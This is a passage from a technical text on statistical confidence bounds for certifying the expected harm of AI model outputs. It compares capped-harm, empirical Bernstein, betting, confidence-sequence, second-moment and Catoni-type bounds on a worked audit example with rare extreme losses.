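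The bound can still hold when the cap is wrong. If losses of 10,000 occurred only once in 200,000 conversations, in addition to the original losses of 1,000, the expected harm would be 0.12, still below the bound of 0.39. But the bound would hold only by luck, because the evaluator can't tell from the sample how much room for error there is.

One reply is that the evaluator should certify only the *capped harm*, meaning the expected harm when every loss above B counts as B, and deal with the rest separately. For a loss X,

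E[X] = E[min(X, B)] + E[max(X − B, 0)].

The layered bound is valid for the first term, the capped harm, however large the worst loss is. When the extreme loss is 10,000, the capped harm is still 0.07, so the bound of 0.39 holds. But the bound does not cover the second term, which is 0.45, or 87% of the expected harm.

Counting can bound how often losses exceed the cap, but not how large those losses are. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar result about deciding whether to continue training a model. Limiting how often a decision rule goes wrong can't guarantee a positive expected benefit if its mistakes can cause arbitrarily large losses.

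Certifying capped harm is still a good idea if the evaluator says that it is capped and sets a separate requirement for harm above the cap. In the most common audit sample, the evaluator could report that capped harm is at most 0.39 and that losses above 1,000 occur at most once in about 2,700 conversations. Both statements hold together with 95% confidence, and neither depends on the cap being right. The remaining harm depends on how far losses exceed the cap. An average excess of 1,000 would add at most 0.37 to expected harm, while one of a million could add up to 369.

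## Empirical Bernstein and betting bounds for capped losses

A layered bound treats every loss in a band as equal to the band's upper limit. Empirical Bernstein and betting bounds instead use the exact size of each loss and need only the severity cap B. An empirical Bernstein bound starts from the sample average and standard deviation, as the normal bound does, but adds a term proportional to B. A betting bound comes from an imaginary gambler who bets that the mean is lower than some candidate value. On the most common audit sample, the best-known empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.88, and a sensible betting bound is about half that.

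### What the variance adds

Hoeffding's bound, x̄ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)), uses only the average and the cap, so it must allow for the largest variance the cap permits. That variance occurs when half the losses are 0 and half are B, which gives a standard deviation of B/2, or 500 in the audit example. The true standard deviation is 7.07, so Hoeffding's radius of 12.2 is far larger than necessary.

Bernstein's bound uses the variance as well:

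U = x̄ + σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) + B log(1/δ)/(3n).

The middle term is proportional to σ and equals Hoeffding's radius when σ is B/2. The last term, the *cap term*, allows for the skewness that a few losses near B can cause. It falls like 1/n, much faster than the middle term, so it hardly matters in large samples.

In the audit example, the middle term is 0.17 and the cap term is 0.10. On the most common sample, the bound is 0.29, just under the floor of 0.30 from the previous section. It can be lower because the floor applies to methods that use only the cap, and here the evaluator also knows σ.

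Evaluators rarely know σ, and replacing it with the sample standard deviation s doesn't always give a valid interval, as Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026) warn in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*. With s, the most common sample in the audit example would give a bound of 0.12. If extreme losses were three times as common, with a probability of 3 in 20,000, the expected harm would be 0.17, but 22% of samples would still contain no extreme loss and give a bound of about 0.12, so coverage would be 78%.

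### Replacing the true variance with the sample variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved that the substitution works if the evaluator pays for it with a larger cap term. For losses between 0 and B, their bound is

U = x̄ + s√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 7B log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof divides the error probability δ into two halves. One half goes to Bernstein's bound, which is why log(1/δ) becomes log(2/δ). The other half goes to an upper bound on the unknown standard deviation:

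σ ≤ s + B√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

This second inequality depends on the cap. Because no loss exceeds B, replacing one loss in the sample can lower n times the sample variance by at most B². Maurer and Pontil use this limit to show that the sample variance rarely falls far below the true variance.

Substituting the upper bound on σ into Bernstein's middle term gives s√(2 log(2/δ)/n) plus at most 2B log(2/δ)/(n − 1). Bernstein's cap term adds at most B log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), and the coefficients 2 and 1/3 sum to the constant 7/3. Bernstein's inequality and the bound on σ each fail with probability at most δ/2, so the final bound fails with probability at most δ.

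The most common audit sample has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The variance term is

0.14 × √(2 × 3.69/10,000) ≈ 0.004,

and the cap term is

7 × 1,000 × 3.69/(3 × 9,999) ≈ 0.86.

The bound is therefore about 0.88, more than twelve times the true expected harm of 0.07.

This bound is loose, but it is valid where the normal bound fails because it allows for error in the estimate of σ. The normal bound assumes that σ is close to 0.14. After the same sample, Maurer and Pontil's calculation allows σ to be as high as 27.3, a range that includes the true value of 7.07. About 0.74 of the 0.86 in the cap term accounts for this uncertainty about σ, and the remaining 0.12 comes from Bernstein's bound itself. With 10,000 conversations, the cap term alone exceeds the true mean of 0.07, so the bound is above that mean in every possible sample.

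### When the cap term stops mattering

In the audit example, the variance term exceeds the cap term after about 200,000 conversations, assuming that s is close to σ by then. A sample of that size contains ten extreme losses on average. More generally, if nearly all the variance comes from losses at the cap, the two terms are equal when the sample contains about ten such losses, whatever the cap and however rare the losses are.

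For a system with only routine losses, σ is 0.14, and the cap term would be larger than the σ term until the evaluator had scored about 500 million conversations. The bound still allows for losses of 1,000, which this system never causes, because the data can't rule them out.

On samples with no losses, Maurer and Pontil's bound is 2.9 times the floor. The layered bound does much better on the most common audit sample, at 0.33 with a good split of δ. But it needs well-chosen bands, while the empirical Bernstein bound adapts automatically and can be much tighter than Hoeffding's when the cap is modest. For example, if 4% of 10,000 conversations have a loss of 5 on a ten-point rubric, the average loss is 0.2, Hoeffding's radius is 0.12 and Maurer and Pontil's is 0.035.

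### Betting that the mean is lower

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from a game. To test whether the expected harm could be as high as m, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it is lower. After each loss X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − X).

The number λ is the stake. The gambler's wealth grows when the loss is below m and shrinks when it is above m. Wealth must never become negative, even when X = B, so the stake can be at most 1/(B − m).

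If the true mean is m or higher, the average of m − X is zero or negative, so no bet is profitable on average and the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with 1/δ or more is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, a gambler who turns 1 into 20 has produced good evidence that the mean is below m. The evaluator runs the same game for every candidate m, and the upper confidence bound is the smallest value above which the gambler's wealth reaches 20 for every candidate.

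The largest possible stake, λ = 1/(B − m), recovers the floor exactly. Each loss of zero then multiplies wealth by B/(B − m), so wealth after n zeros is (1 − m/B)⁻ⁿ, which reaches 1/δ when m equals B(1 − δ^(1/n)).

In general, the largest stake multiplies wealth by (B − X)/(B − m). A routine loss of 1 therefore costs the gambler only about 0.1% of current wealth, and 200 of them cost about 18%. On the most common audit sample, the bound is 0.32, slightly above the floor.

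But a loss of 1,000 multiplies the gambler's wealth by zero, and no later run of harmless conversations can restore it. The wealth therefore never reaches 20 for any m below the cap, so the bound is 1,000, which is valid but useless. This happens in 39% of samples from the audit system.

### Smaller stakes

The gambler can avoid losing everything by staking only a share c of the maximum, so that a loss at the cap multiplies wealth by 1 − c instead of zero. But the gambler then gains less from each harmless conversation, so the bound on a sample with no extreme loss is higher. The table shows this for the audit example. All samples contain 200 routine losses, and the last row gives Maurer and Pontil's bound for comparison.

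| Stake | No extreme loss | One extreme loss | Two extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the maximum | 0.32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Half the wealth at 100%, half at 50% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.47 |

In the fifth row, the gambler hedges differently, dividing the initial wealth between two stakes and adding up the results at the end. Expected wealth is still at most 1, so the bound is valid, and an extreme loss ruins only one of the two halves. A single stake of 90% does better here in all three columns, but splitting the wealth is useful when the evaluator doesn't know which stake will suit the data.

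The gambler must choose each stake before seeing the loss it applies to. Otherwise, the gambler could stake the maximum on every harmless conversation and nothing on the extreme ones. On data from the audit system, this would give a bound of about 0.32 however many extreme losses the sample contained. If extreme losses occurred once in 2,000 conversations, the expected harm would be 0.52, so the bound would almost always be too low.

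However, the stake can depend on earlier losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a stake inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the losses seen so far, limited to 50% or 75% of the maximum. The estimated standard deviation starts high, so the first bets are small. On the most common audit sample, the stake reaches a 75% limit within the first 400 conversations, and the bound is again about 0.42.

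Awkwardly, this rule can give a different bound for the same losses in a different order. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the gambler's final wealth over many random orders. For their closely related empirical Bernstein bound, they found that such averaging neither helps nor hurts.

### How close this is to the best possible bound

Betting leads to good bounds because the game is fair. Each loss X multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(m − X), so the gambler breaks even on average when the mean is exactly m. Hoeffding's bound also corresponds to a game, with the factor exp(λ(m − X) − λ²B²/8), but in that game the gambler usually expects to lose money at the same mean, so it takes more data for wealth to reach 20. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every perfectly fair game for capped losses with a given mean has the form 1 + λ(m − X), so only the choice of stakes can be improved.

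*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that, as n grows, betting with suitable stakes gives two-sided intervals at least as narrow as those from Bernstein's bound with a known variance, which are narrower than Maurer and Pontil's. The differences are modest. For one-sided 95% bounds, the radius approaches 2.45σ/√n for Bernstein and 2.72σ/√n for Maurer and Pontil, compared with 1.645σ/√n for the normal bound.

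That ranking ignores the cap term, so it has little to do with the audit example at 10,000 conversations. Another result in the same paper is more relevant because it applies at any sample size. Shekhar and Ramdas measure how far the real loss distribution is from the closest distribution with mean m. Their measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average evidence per observation, on a logarithmic scale, that data from one distribution provide against the other. If the divergence is well below log(1/δ)/n, n observations aren't enough to tell the two apart reliably, and a valid interval has to include m.

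Among systems with mean loss m, the one most similar to a system that never causes harm causes a loss equal to the cap B with probability m/B. With a cap of 1,000 and 10,000 conversations, Shekhar and Ramdas's formula then gives a minimum width of about 0.26 for a 95% interval. This is close to the floor of 0.30, which comes from a quite different argument.

They also prove that the betting interval is at most twice the width given by a nearly identical formula, in which log(1/δ) is replaced by log(1/δ) plus a term of order log n. In the audit example, with 10,000 conversations, log n is 9.2 and log(1/δ) is only 3.0. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a betting bound is close to the best possible one there, although the direct calculation shows that some are.

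### Measured widths

In simulations, betting intervals are usually the narrowest. Shekhar and Ramdas found that betting gave the narrowest intervals of several methods on 0/1 data with means of 0.5 and 0.95. Jain and colleagues used the methods to measure the error of numerical integrals and found betting intervals usually narrower than empirical Bernstein ones. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the largest gains on asymmetric data with a small variance.

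Harm scores are also asymmetric, but these test cases are much less asymmetric than the audit example. A mean of 0.95 for a 0/1 variable is equivalent to a 5% harm rate, so even 100 observations contain about five of the rarer outcome.

The usual proofs of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds use the average of an exponential function of the losses. Vidmantas Bentkus tightened these bounds by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, compared the three methods on 0/1 data with a mean of 0.25, giving each the true variance and allowing an error probability of 5%. Averaged over 300 trials and sample sizes up to 3,000, Hoeffding's bound failed 0.2% of the time, Bernstein's 0.6% and Bentkus's 1.4%. All three were more cautious than the 5% allowance required, though Bentkus's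 was the closest to it.

The same paper identifies the hardest distribution for a given variance and cap. It has only two values, and the higher one is the cap. With a variance of 50 and a cap of 1,000, the cap has a probability of almost exactly 1 in 20,000. Apart from its routine losses, the audit example is therefore nearly the worst case for any method that relies on a cap and a variance. This helps explain why none of the bounds gets very close to 0.07.

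### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Many evaluators would rather stop as soon as the bound is low enough, or keep checking a system after its release, than fix n in advance. The two-step test in the previous section showed that the exact binomial bound doesn't allow this.

*Ville's inequality* strengthens Markov's inequality by showing that, if the true mean is at least m, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is still at most δ. The evaluator can therefore check a betting bound after every conversation and stop at any time. Statisticians call a series of intervals with this property a *confidence sequence*. If the mean stays constant, the evaluator can report the lowest upper bound obtained so far.

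Suppose a regulator requires a harm rate below 0.1%, and the evaluator bets against that rate with 75% of the maximum stake. If no output is harmful, the evaluator's wealth reaches 20, the level needed to pass, after 3,992 outputs. Each harmful output divides the wealth by four, which takes about 1,850 more harmless outputs to recover. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the evaluator continues. The exact binomial bound requires only 2,995 outputs if none are harmful, or 4,742 outputs if one is harmful, but the evaluator must choose between these two plans before starting.

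This flexibility makes the bound looser in the long run. The radius shrinks like 1/√n when the sample size is fixed, but no faster than √(log log n / n) when the bound must hold at every sample size. The extra factor is small, since log log n is only 5.2 even when n is 10⁸⁰. But formulas designed to achieve this rate tend to be loose at realistic sample sizes, and many practical ones have a radius that shrinks like √(log n / n) instead.

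Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a formula of this kind that an evaluator can compute without testing a range of candidate means. In their simulations, its intervals were wider than those from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's formula at first, but narrower from somewhere between 500 and 1,000 observations onward. The formula also remains valid when the mean changes over time, for example because the developer updates the model. In one simulation, the mean dropped abruptly from 0.8 to 0.2. The Chugg and Ramdas intervals kept covering the running average of the mean, while the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas intervals, which assume a constant mean, stopped covering it.

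Averaging over the whole period can keep an evaluator from noticing a late rise in harm. If a model becomes much more dangerous after 9,000 safe conversations, the next 1,000 raise the average only a little.

The new formula also works poorly in the audit example. It replaces σ²/2 in the width with the average of −log(1 − d) − d, where d is the distance between a loss and the mean as a fraction of the cap. This expression is close to d²/2 when d is small, so the replacement changes little there. But it grows without limit as d approaches 1, and an extreme loss in the audit example lies almost one cap above the mean. The average is therefore about 17 times σ²/2, and the limiting width is about four times what it would be with a known variance.

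The formula applies only after the losses have varied by a certain total amount. At 10,000 conversations, with the settings that Chugg and Ramdas recommend, the most common audit sample doesn't reach that amount, so the evaluator would have to solve for the bound numerically or choose other settings.

### Extreme events as the effective sample size

The number of conversations is a poor guide to how much an evaluator has learned about extreme losses. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) makes this precise for a related problem, deciding which of two forecasters better predicts rare outcomes. Suppose both state a range that should contain tomorrow's electricity price with 99% probability. When the price falls inside both ranges, the difference between their scores depends only on the widths of the ranges, which were already known. Only a miss, meaning a price outside at least one range,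 provides new information.

Coelho measured how many rounds an empirical Bernstein sequence took to identify the better of two forecasters as the probability that a correct range misses fell from 20% to 0.5%. The number of rounds grew in inverse proportion to the miss probability, but the median number of misses changed much less, staying between 191 and 237 when the worse forecaster's range was too narrow and between 126 and 181 when it was too wide. At a miss probability of 0.5%, a Hoeffding sequence, which depends on the largest possible score difference instead of the variance, needed about 1.4 to 2.7 million rounds, or 50 to 73 times as many as the empirical Bernstein sequence.

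Maurer and Pontil's formula has the same property when extreme losses dominate. Suppose a loss of B occurs with probability p, so that a sample contains k = np such losses on average. These losses contribute pB to the expected harm. If s is close to σ, the radius as a multiple of pB is about

√(7.4/k) + 8.6/k.

As a multiple of pB, the radius depends on n and p only through k. It equals pB when k is about 21 and half of pB when k is about 59. For Hoeffding's bound, the multiple is √(1.5/(kp)), which grows as extreme losses become rarer even if their number, k, stays the same.

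Coelho's empirical Bernstein sequence is valid at every sample size. In simulations, it needed between 1.6 and 2.6 times as many rounds as a test that is given the variance and is valid only at one planned sample size. The extra rounds seem reasonable in exchange for being able to stop at any time, and the increase is far smaller than the difference between empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding.

The Diebold-Mariano test, the usual method for comparing forecasters, relies on a normal approximation that can fail when misses are rare. Until a miss occurs, the forecaster with the narrower range looks better in every round, and the variance looks small. In simulations with two equally good forecasters, 250 rounds and a 1% miss probability, the test wrongly declared the one with the narrower range better 12% to 19% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 2.5%.

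Coelho also compared forecasting methods on seven real data sets, using ranges with 99% target coverage. The Diebold-Mariano test found a significant difference in 54% of comparisons, the empirical Bernstein sequence in 18% and the Hoeffding sequence in none. Coelho also applied the methods to the first half of the data and checked the results against the second half. The direction was right for 90% of the Diebold-Mariano results and for all 15 of the empirical Bernstein results. The empirical Bernstein sequence, which is the valid method, avoided wrong findings but missed many correct ones.

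### Choosing prompts for a language model

Prompt Risk Control, a method from Zollo and colleagues, helps developers choose a language model's system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "be helpful and avoid harmful content". The method scores the model's responses under each candidate prompt, computes an upper confidence bound on the chosen measure of risk, and keeps only the prompts whose bound is below a limit. The developer can then pick whichever remaining prompt gives the most helpful answers.

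Zollo and colleagues bound the mean loss with Hoeffding's bound and with a combination of Hoeffding's and Bentkus's bounds. They tested both on a model that writes short computer programs. The loss was 0 if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests, and 1 otherwise. Over 100 trials with 500 tasks each, the combined bound was tighter than Hoeffding's and close to the average loss on other tasks. This was an easy case for a bound on the mean, since every loss was 0 or 1 and failures were not especially rare.

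Neither bound uses the sample variance. For 0/1 losses this matters little, because the mean already determines the variance. With a wide severity scale, ignoring the sample variance could make the bounds much looser. An evaluator could replace Hoeffding's bound with a betting or empirical Bernstein bound without changing the rest of the procedure, which Zollo and colleagues designed to allow such substitutions.

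Choosing among many prompts makes each bound looser, because every prompt adds another chance that some bound is too low. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of prompts. This increases the bound only moderately, because the number of prompts enters Maurer and Pontil's formula through a logarithm. With 20 prompts, log(2/δ) rises from 3.7 to 6.7, and the bound for a prompt that produced the most common audit sample would rise from 0.88 to about 1.58.

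In their main example, Zollo and colleagues used Detoxify to score a chatbot's toxicity. They had 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 user messages, and wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the most helpful answers failed this requirement on held-out messages. Under that prompt, the model answered a question about sabotaging a roller coaster by suggesting a bomb, whereas it refused under the best prompt that passed.

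They also adapted the method to cases in which the scored messages differ from those the system will face. They had scores for ordinary messages but wanted a bound on the median toxicity of responses to deliberately provocative ones. The uncorrected bound was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. Reweighting the data to resemble the provocative messages gave a valid bound of 0.015, about 18 times the actual median. The correction needs unscored examples of the new messages and assumes that the same message would receive the same kind of response in both settings.

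A percentile is much easier to bound than a mean, and the bound doesn't require a severity cap. But a limit on the 92.5th percentile doesn't restrict how harmful the worst 7.5% of responses can be. In the audit example, the 92.5th percentile is 0, and it would still be 0 if the extreme loss were a million instead of a thousand.

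## Bounds from a known second moment: the plain average and Catoni's estimator

Sometimes an evaluator can't name a largest possible loss but can argue that very large losses are very rare. The evaluator can then use a ceiling M on the second moment instead of a cap on the loss. In the audit example, M is 50, and the most common sample gives an upper bound of 0.19 on expected harm. Every bound based on the cap of 1,000 was at least 0.30.

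### Why the plain average is rarely far too low

One extreme loss can push a sample's average far above the true mean, but no single loss can push it far below, because losses are never negative. The average is too low only when the sample contains fewer large losses than expected, and an upper bound on the second moment limits how much of the expected harm a sample is likely to miss.

Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, proves this in a few lines. For any x ≥ 0,

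e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

Let X be a single loss and β any positive number. Putting x = βX and averaging over the loss distribution gives

E[e^(−βX)] ≤ 1 − βμ + β²M/2 ≤ e^(−βμ + β²M/2),

where the second step uses 1 + y ≤ e^y. For n independent losses the exponents add up, and Markov's inequality then gives

P(x̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ e^(−nβt + nβ²M/2).

The right-hand side is smallest at β = t/M, where it equals e^(−nt²/(2M)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the upper confidence bound

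U = x̄ + √(2M log(1/δ)/n).

With M = 50 and 10,000 conversations, the radius is 0.173. The most common audit sample has an average of 0.02, so the bound is 0.193. Chebyshev's inequality gave a bound of 0.33 for the same M and sample.

Maurer credits the proof to Colin McDiarmid and says that any practical use of the result remains to be seen. Bernstein's inequality is slightly stronger when all the losses have the same mean, but it uses the variance rather than the second moment. For rare harms the variance and second moment are nearly equal, so the evaluator loses almost nothing by using Maurer's bound.

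No valid method that uses only M can give a much lower bound than the plain average after a harmless sample. Suppose a system causes a loss of 408 once in 3,338 conversations and no other harm. Its second moment is also 50, its expected harm is 0.122, and 5% of samples of 10,000 conversations contain no harm. A method that reported less than 0.122 after a harmless sample would therefore fail for this system, or for one very like it, more than 5% of the time. In general, the lowest valid bound after a harmless sample is about √(M log(1/δ)/n), and the plain average's bound is √2 times as high.

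The proof also works for an evaluator who wants to stop early. The product of the factors e^(β(μ − X) − β²M/2) behaves like the wealth of the gambler in the previous section, because its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality,

x̄ + βM/2 + log(1/δ)/(βt)

is then an upper bound that holds at every sample size t at once, as long as the evaluator fixes β in advance. With β chosen for 10,000 conversations, the radius is 0.26 after 5,000 conversations and 0.173 after 10,000. It never falls below 0.087, so an evaluator who expects to continue for much longer should start with a smaller β.

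### When the variance may be infinite

A power-law tail with a tail index of 0.6 has a finite mean but an infinite second moment, so no M exists. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, shows that the plain average still gives a bound if the evaluator has a ceiling on a lower moment. Let M_p be a ceiling on the mean of X^p, for some p above 1 and at most 2. The radius is then

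M_p^(1/p) × (p log(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p),

which is Maurer's radius when p = 2. The proof is the same, except that e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p replaces the first inequality. For the tail index of 0.6, p = 1.5 would work.

In the audit example, the mean of X^1.5 is 1.6. With that as the ceiling, the radius is 0.132 and the bound on the most common sample is 0.15. This bound is lower than the one from the second moment because the two ceilings exclude different systems. A ceiling of 1.6 on the mean of X^1.5 allows more losses of 10,000 than a ceiling of 50 on the second moment does, but it allows fewer losses of a few hundred, and those produce the worst case at this sample size. However, the radius for p = 1.5 shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so the second moment gives the tighter bound from about 51,000 conversations onward.

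*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) recovers the same bound with the same constants and extends it in two ways that matter for evaluation. First, the losses can come from different distributions. An evaluator can test a fixed number of prompts from each of several categories and use the average of the categories' moments, but the result then bounds the average expected harm over that mix of prompts.

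Second, Eshima and colleagues bound the expected harm of many candidate systems at once, even infinitely many. Every candidate's expected harm is at most its sample average plus the radius above plus twice the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the candidates' losses can match random noise. A developer who tunes a system on the test prompts and then reports the best version needs such a correction. But limiting the moments doesn't make the complexity small, and the bound is useless if the set of candidates is too flexible.

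### With only a severity cap

The second-moment bound is also useful to an evaluator who has a cap B and no other information. If no loss exceeds B, then X² ≤ BX, so the second moment is at most Bμ. Maurer states the resulting inequality, in which the unknown mean appears on both sides:

μ − x̄ ≤ √(2Bμ log(1/δ)/n).

This is a quadratic in √μ. Writing a for 2B log(1/δ)/n, its solution is

U = ((√a + √(a + 4x̄))/2)².

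In the audit example, a is 0.60, and the most common sample gives a bound of 0.64. This is tighter than Maurer and Pontil's 0.88 and doesn't use the sample variance, but it is looser than a sensible betting bound. Maurer also notes that when every loss has the same cap, Hoeffding's older relative-entropy bound is tighter, and here it gives 0.38.

The evaluator who knows M gets a bound of 0.19, half the previous one. It is lower because knowing M rules out a second moment of several hundred, which the cap alone would allow.

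### What one extreme loss does to the average

The plain average gives a valid bound, but a safe system can easily fail an audit that uses it. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a single loss of 1,000 raises the average by 0.1 and the bound from 0.19 to 0.29. If the limit is 0.25, the system fails in 39% of samples, although its expected harm is 0.07.

The plain average can be less accurate when losses are larger and rarer. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, constructs distributions for which it misses by nearly as much as Chebyshev's inequality allows. For harm scores, a similar example is a system that causes a loss of 3,162 once in 200,000 conversations and no other harm. Its second moment is 50 and its expected harm is 0.016. About 5% of samples contain one such loss, and in those samples the bound is 0.49, about 31 times the expected harm.

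This matters more at strict confidence levels. If a developer compares 20 system prompts and divides δ equally among them, the bound on each estimate may fail with a probability of only 0.25%. At that level, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the plain average is at most 1.41 above the true mean, while the estimator described next is guaranteed to be at most 0.24 above it.

### Catoni's estimator

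The plain average is the number θ for which the differences X − θ add up to zero. Catoni damps the large differences before adding them up. The estimate θ̂ is the solution of

ψ(α(X₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(α(Xₙ − θ)) = 0,

where the *influence function* ψ is

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0,

ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary losses count almost in full. For large x, it grows only logarithmically. This damping starts at differences of roughly 1/α, where α is the *scale parameter*. The left-hand side falls as θ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

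The choice of ψ looks arbitrary until one compares it with Maurer's proof. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for non-negative x but fails for negative x, so Maurer's proof can bound errors in only one direction. Catoni's function satisfies

e^(−ψ(x)) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 and e^(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2

for every x, positive or negative. Both directions then have the same kind of proof.

For an upper confidence bound, the evaluator needs to know that θ̂ is rarely much too low. Let v be a ceiling on the variance and R(θ) the left-hand side of the equation for θ̂. The first inequality gives

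E[e^(−R(θ))] ≤ exp(−nα(μ − θ) + (nα²/2)(v + (μ − θ)²)).

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(θ) > nα(μ − θ) − (nα²/2)(v + (μ − θ)²) − log(1/δ).

Now take θ = μ − η. If the right-hand side is zero or more, then R is still positive at μ − η, so the solution θ̂ must lie above μ − η. Catoni chooses

α = √(2 log(1/δ)/(n(v + η²))),

which makes the right-hand side exactly zero when

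η = √(2v log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))).

This η is the radius, and the upper confidence bound is θ̂ + η. The proof requires n to be greater than 2 log(1/δ), which is about 6 for a 95% bound. The mirror-image argument shows that θ̂ exceeds μ + η with probability at most δ. Lugosi and Mendelson point out that v only needs to be an upper bound on the true variance. An upper bound on the second moment therefore works as v, since the variance is never larger than the second moment.

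The factor √2 in the radius is the best possible when δ is very small. At δ = 0.05 the radius is about 2.45σ/√n, the same as for Bernstein's bound in large samples.

### The estimator on the audit example

With v = 50 and 10,000 conversations, the radius is 0.173, the same as for the plain average to three decimal places. For harm scores, Catoni's estimator makes a safe system less likely to fail because of an extreme loss, but it doesn't make the bound any safer.

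The scale parameter is 0.00346, so damping starts at losses of around 289. A loss of 1 counts as 1, a loss of 100 as 98, 1,000 as about 680, 10,000 as about 1,860, and a million as about 4,500.

Other choices of ψ can damp large losses much more. Catoni proves the same guarantee for any non-decreasing ψ between two limiting curves, and the function above is the curve that damps least. The curve that damps most equals log 2 for every x above 1, so every loss above about 289 in the audit example counts as 200. The table compares the upper bounds for samples with 200 routine losses.

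| Extreme losses in sample | Plain average | Least damping | Most damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.329 | 0.233 |

If the limit is 0.25, the audit system passes in 61% of samples with the plain average or the least damping, and in about 99% with the most damping. Catoni suggests the least damping for someone who wants to stay close to the plain average, which is the best estimator for normal data. An evaluator of harm has little reason to expect normal data, so the stronger damping seems the better choice. The evaluator must choose the damping before seeing the sample, as with the bands and stakes in the earlier sections.

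In Catoni's experiments, on samples of 100 to 2,000 draws from mixtures of two or three normal distributions, the new estimators gave narrower confidence intervals, in some cases by a quarter or more. Those mixtures are much milder than the audit example.

### Does the method discard the harm it should measure?

The estimate θ̂ reduces the influence of the worst conversations, so on average it underestimates the expected harm. Over many samples from the audit system, it averages about 0.054 with the least damping and 0.03 with the most, while the true expected harm is 0.07. θ̂ is an intermediate result, and nobody should publish it by itself as an estimate of the harm.

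The certificate is θ̂ + η, though, and the radius η adds more than the damping removes. With one extreme loss in the sample, the least damping lowers the average by 0.032 and the radius adds 0.173. The radius is this large because M includes extreme losses at their full squared size, whether or not they appear in the sample.

Catoni also distinguishes the method from ordinary robust statistics, which treats outliers as contamination and may estimate something other than the mean. His estimator always targets the mean, and it damps large losses less as the sample grows. With a million conversations, it counts a loss of 1,000 as 984.

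The objection is still partly right, because once the damping is strong, the bound depends mostly on M and very little on how many extreme losses the sample contains. The evaluator should therefore check whether the sample is consistent with M. If the second moment is at most 50, a loss of 1,000 or more has a probability of at most 1/20,000, and the chance of three or more in 10,000 conversations is at most 1.4%. An evaluator who sees three should doubt M and issue no certificate. This check can't add false certificates, because it can only lead to a refusal. A single loss of 10,000 is even stronger evidence against M, since it would appear in at most 0.5% of samples. Unfortunately, the damping also helps most on samples like this.

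### Estimators that don't need the variance

Catoni's α depends on the variance ceiling, and several researchers have tried to remove this dependence. Catoni computes an interval for each of many possible ceilings and takes the middle of the smallest interval that is consistent with all the larger ones. This roughly doubles the error.

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, avoid this loss. They start from a median-of-means estimate, κ. They then remove a fraction of each observation, proportional to its squared distance from κ and never more than all of it, until the removed fractions add up to (1/3) log(1/δ) observations. The estimate is the average after replacing whatever they removed by κ. For any distribution with finite variance, its error is at most

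(1 + o(1)) × σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as δ and log(1/δ)/n go to zero.

The amount comes from counts of rare events. When harmful outputs are rare, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, which is slightly skewed to the right. Lee and Valiant show that subtracting (1/3) log(1/δ) from the count corrects for the skew. At δ = 0.05, this is almost exactly one event. In an audit sample with one extreme loss, their method therefore discards 99.8% of that loss, and the estimate is about 0.02, the same as for a sample with no extreme loss.

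This is a good estimate by their standard, because 0.02 is within 0.173 of 0.07. But the evaluator can't calculate the 0.173 without σ, which the sample can't supply. Even an evaluator who knew σ wouldn't know how large the o(1) term is at δ = 0.05, whereas Catoni's radius has no such term. For certification, then, a method that works without the variance offers no advantage over one that requires it.

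An evaluator could use an upper bound on the kurtosis instead of one on the variance. Catoni shows that the evaluator can then estimate the variance reliably from the sample and use that estimate to calculate a radius. However, the sample has to be large relative to the kurtosis. The audit example's kurtosis is about 20,000, so Catoni's condition would require more than two million conversations. For a sample of 10,000, Catoni's rule of thumb allows a kurtosis of about 60.

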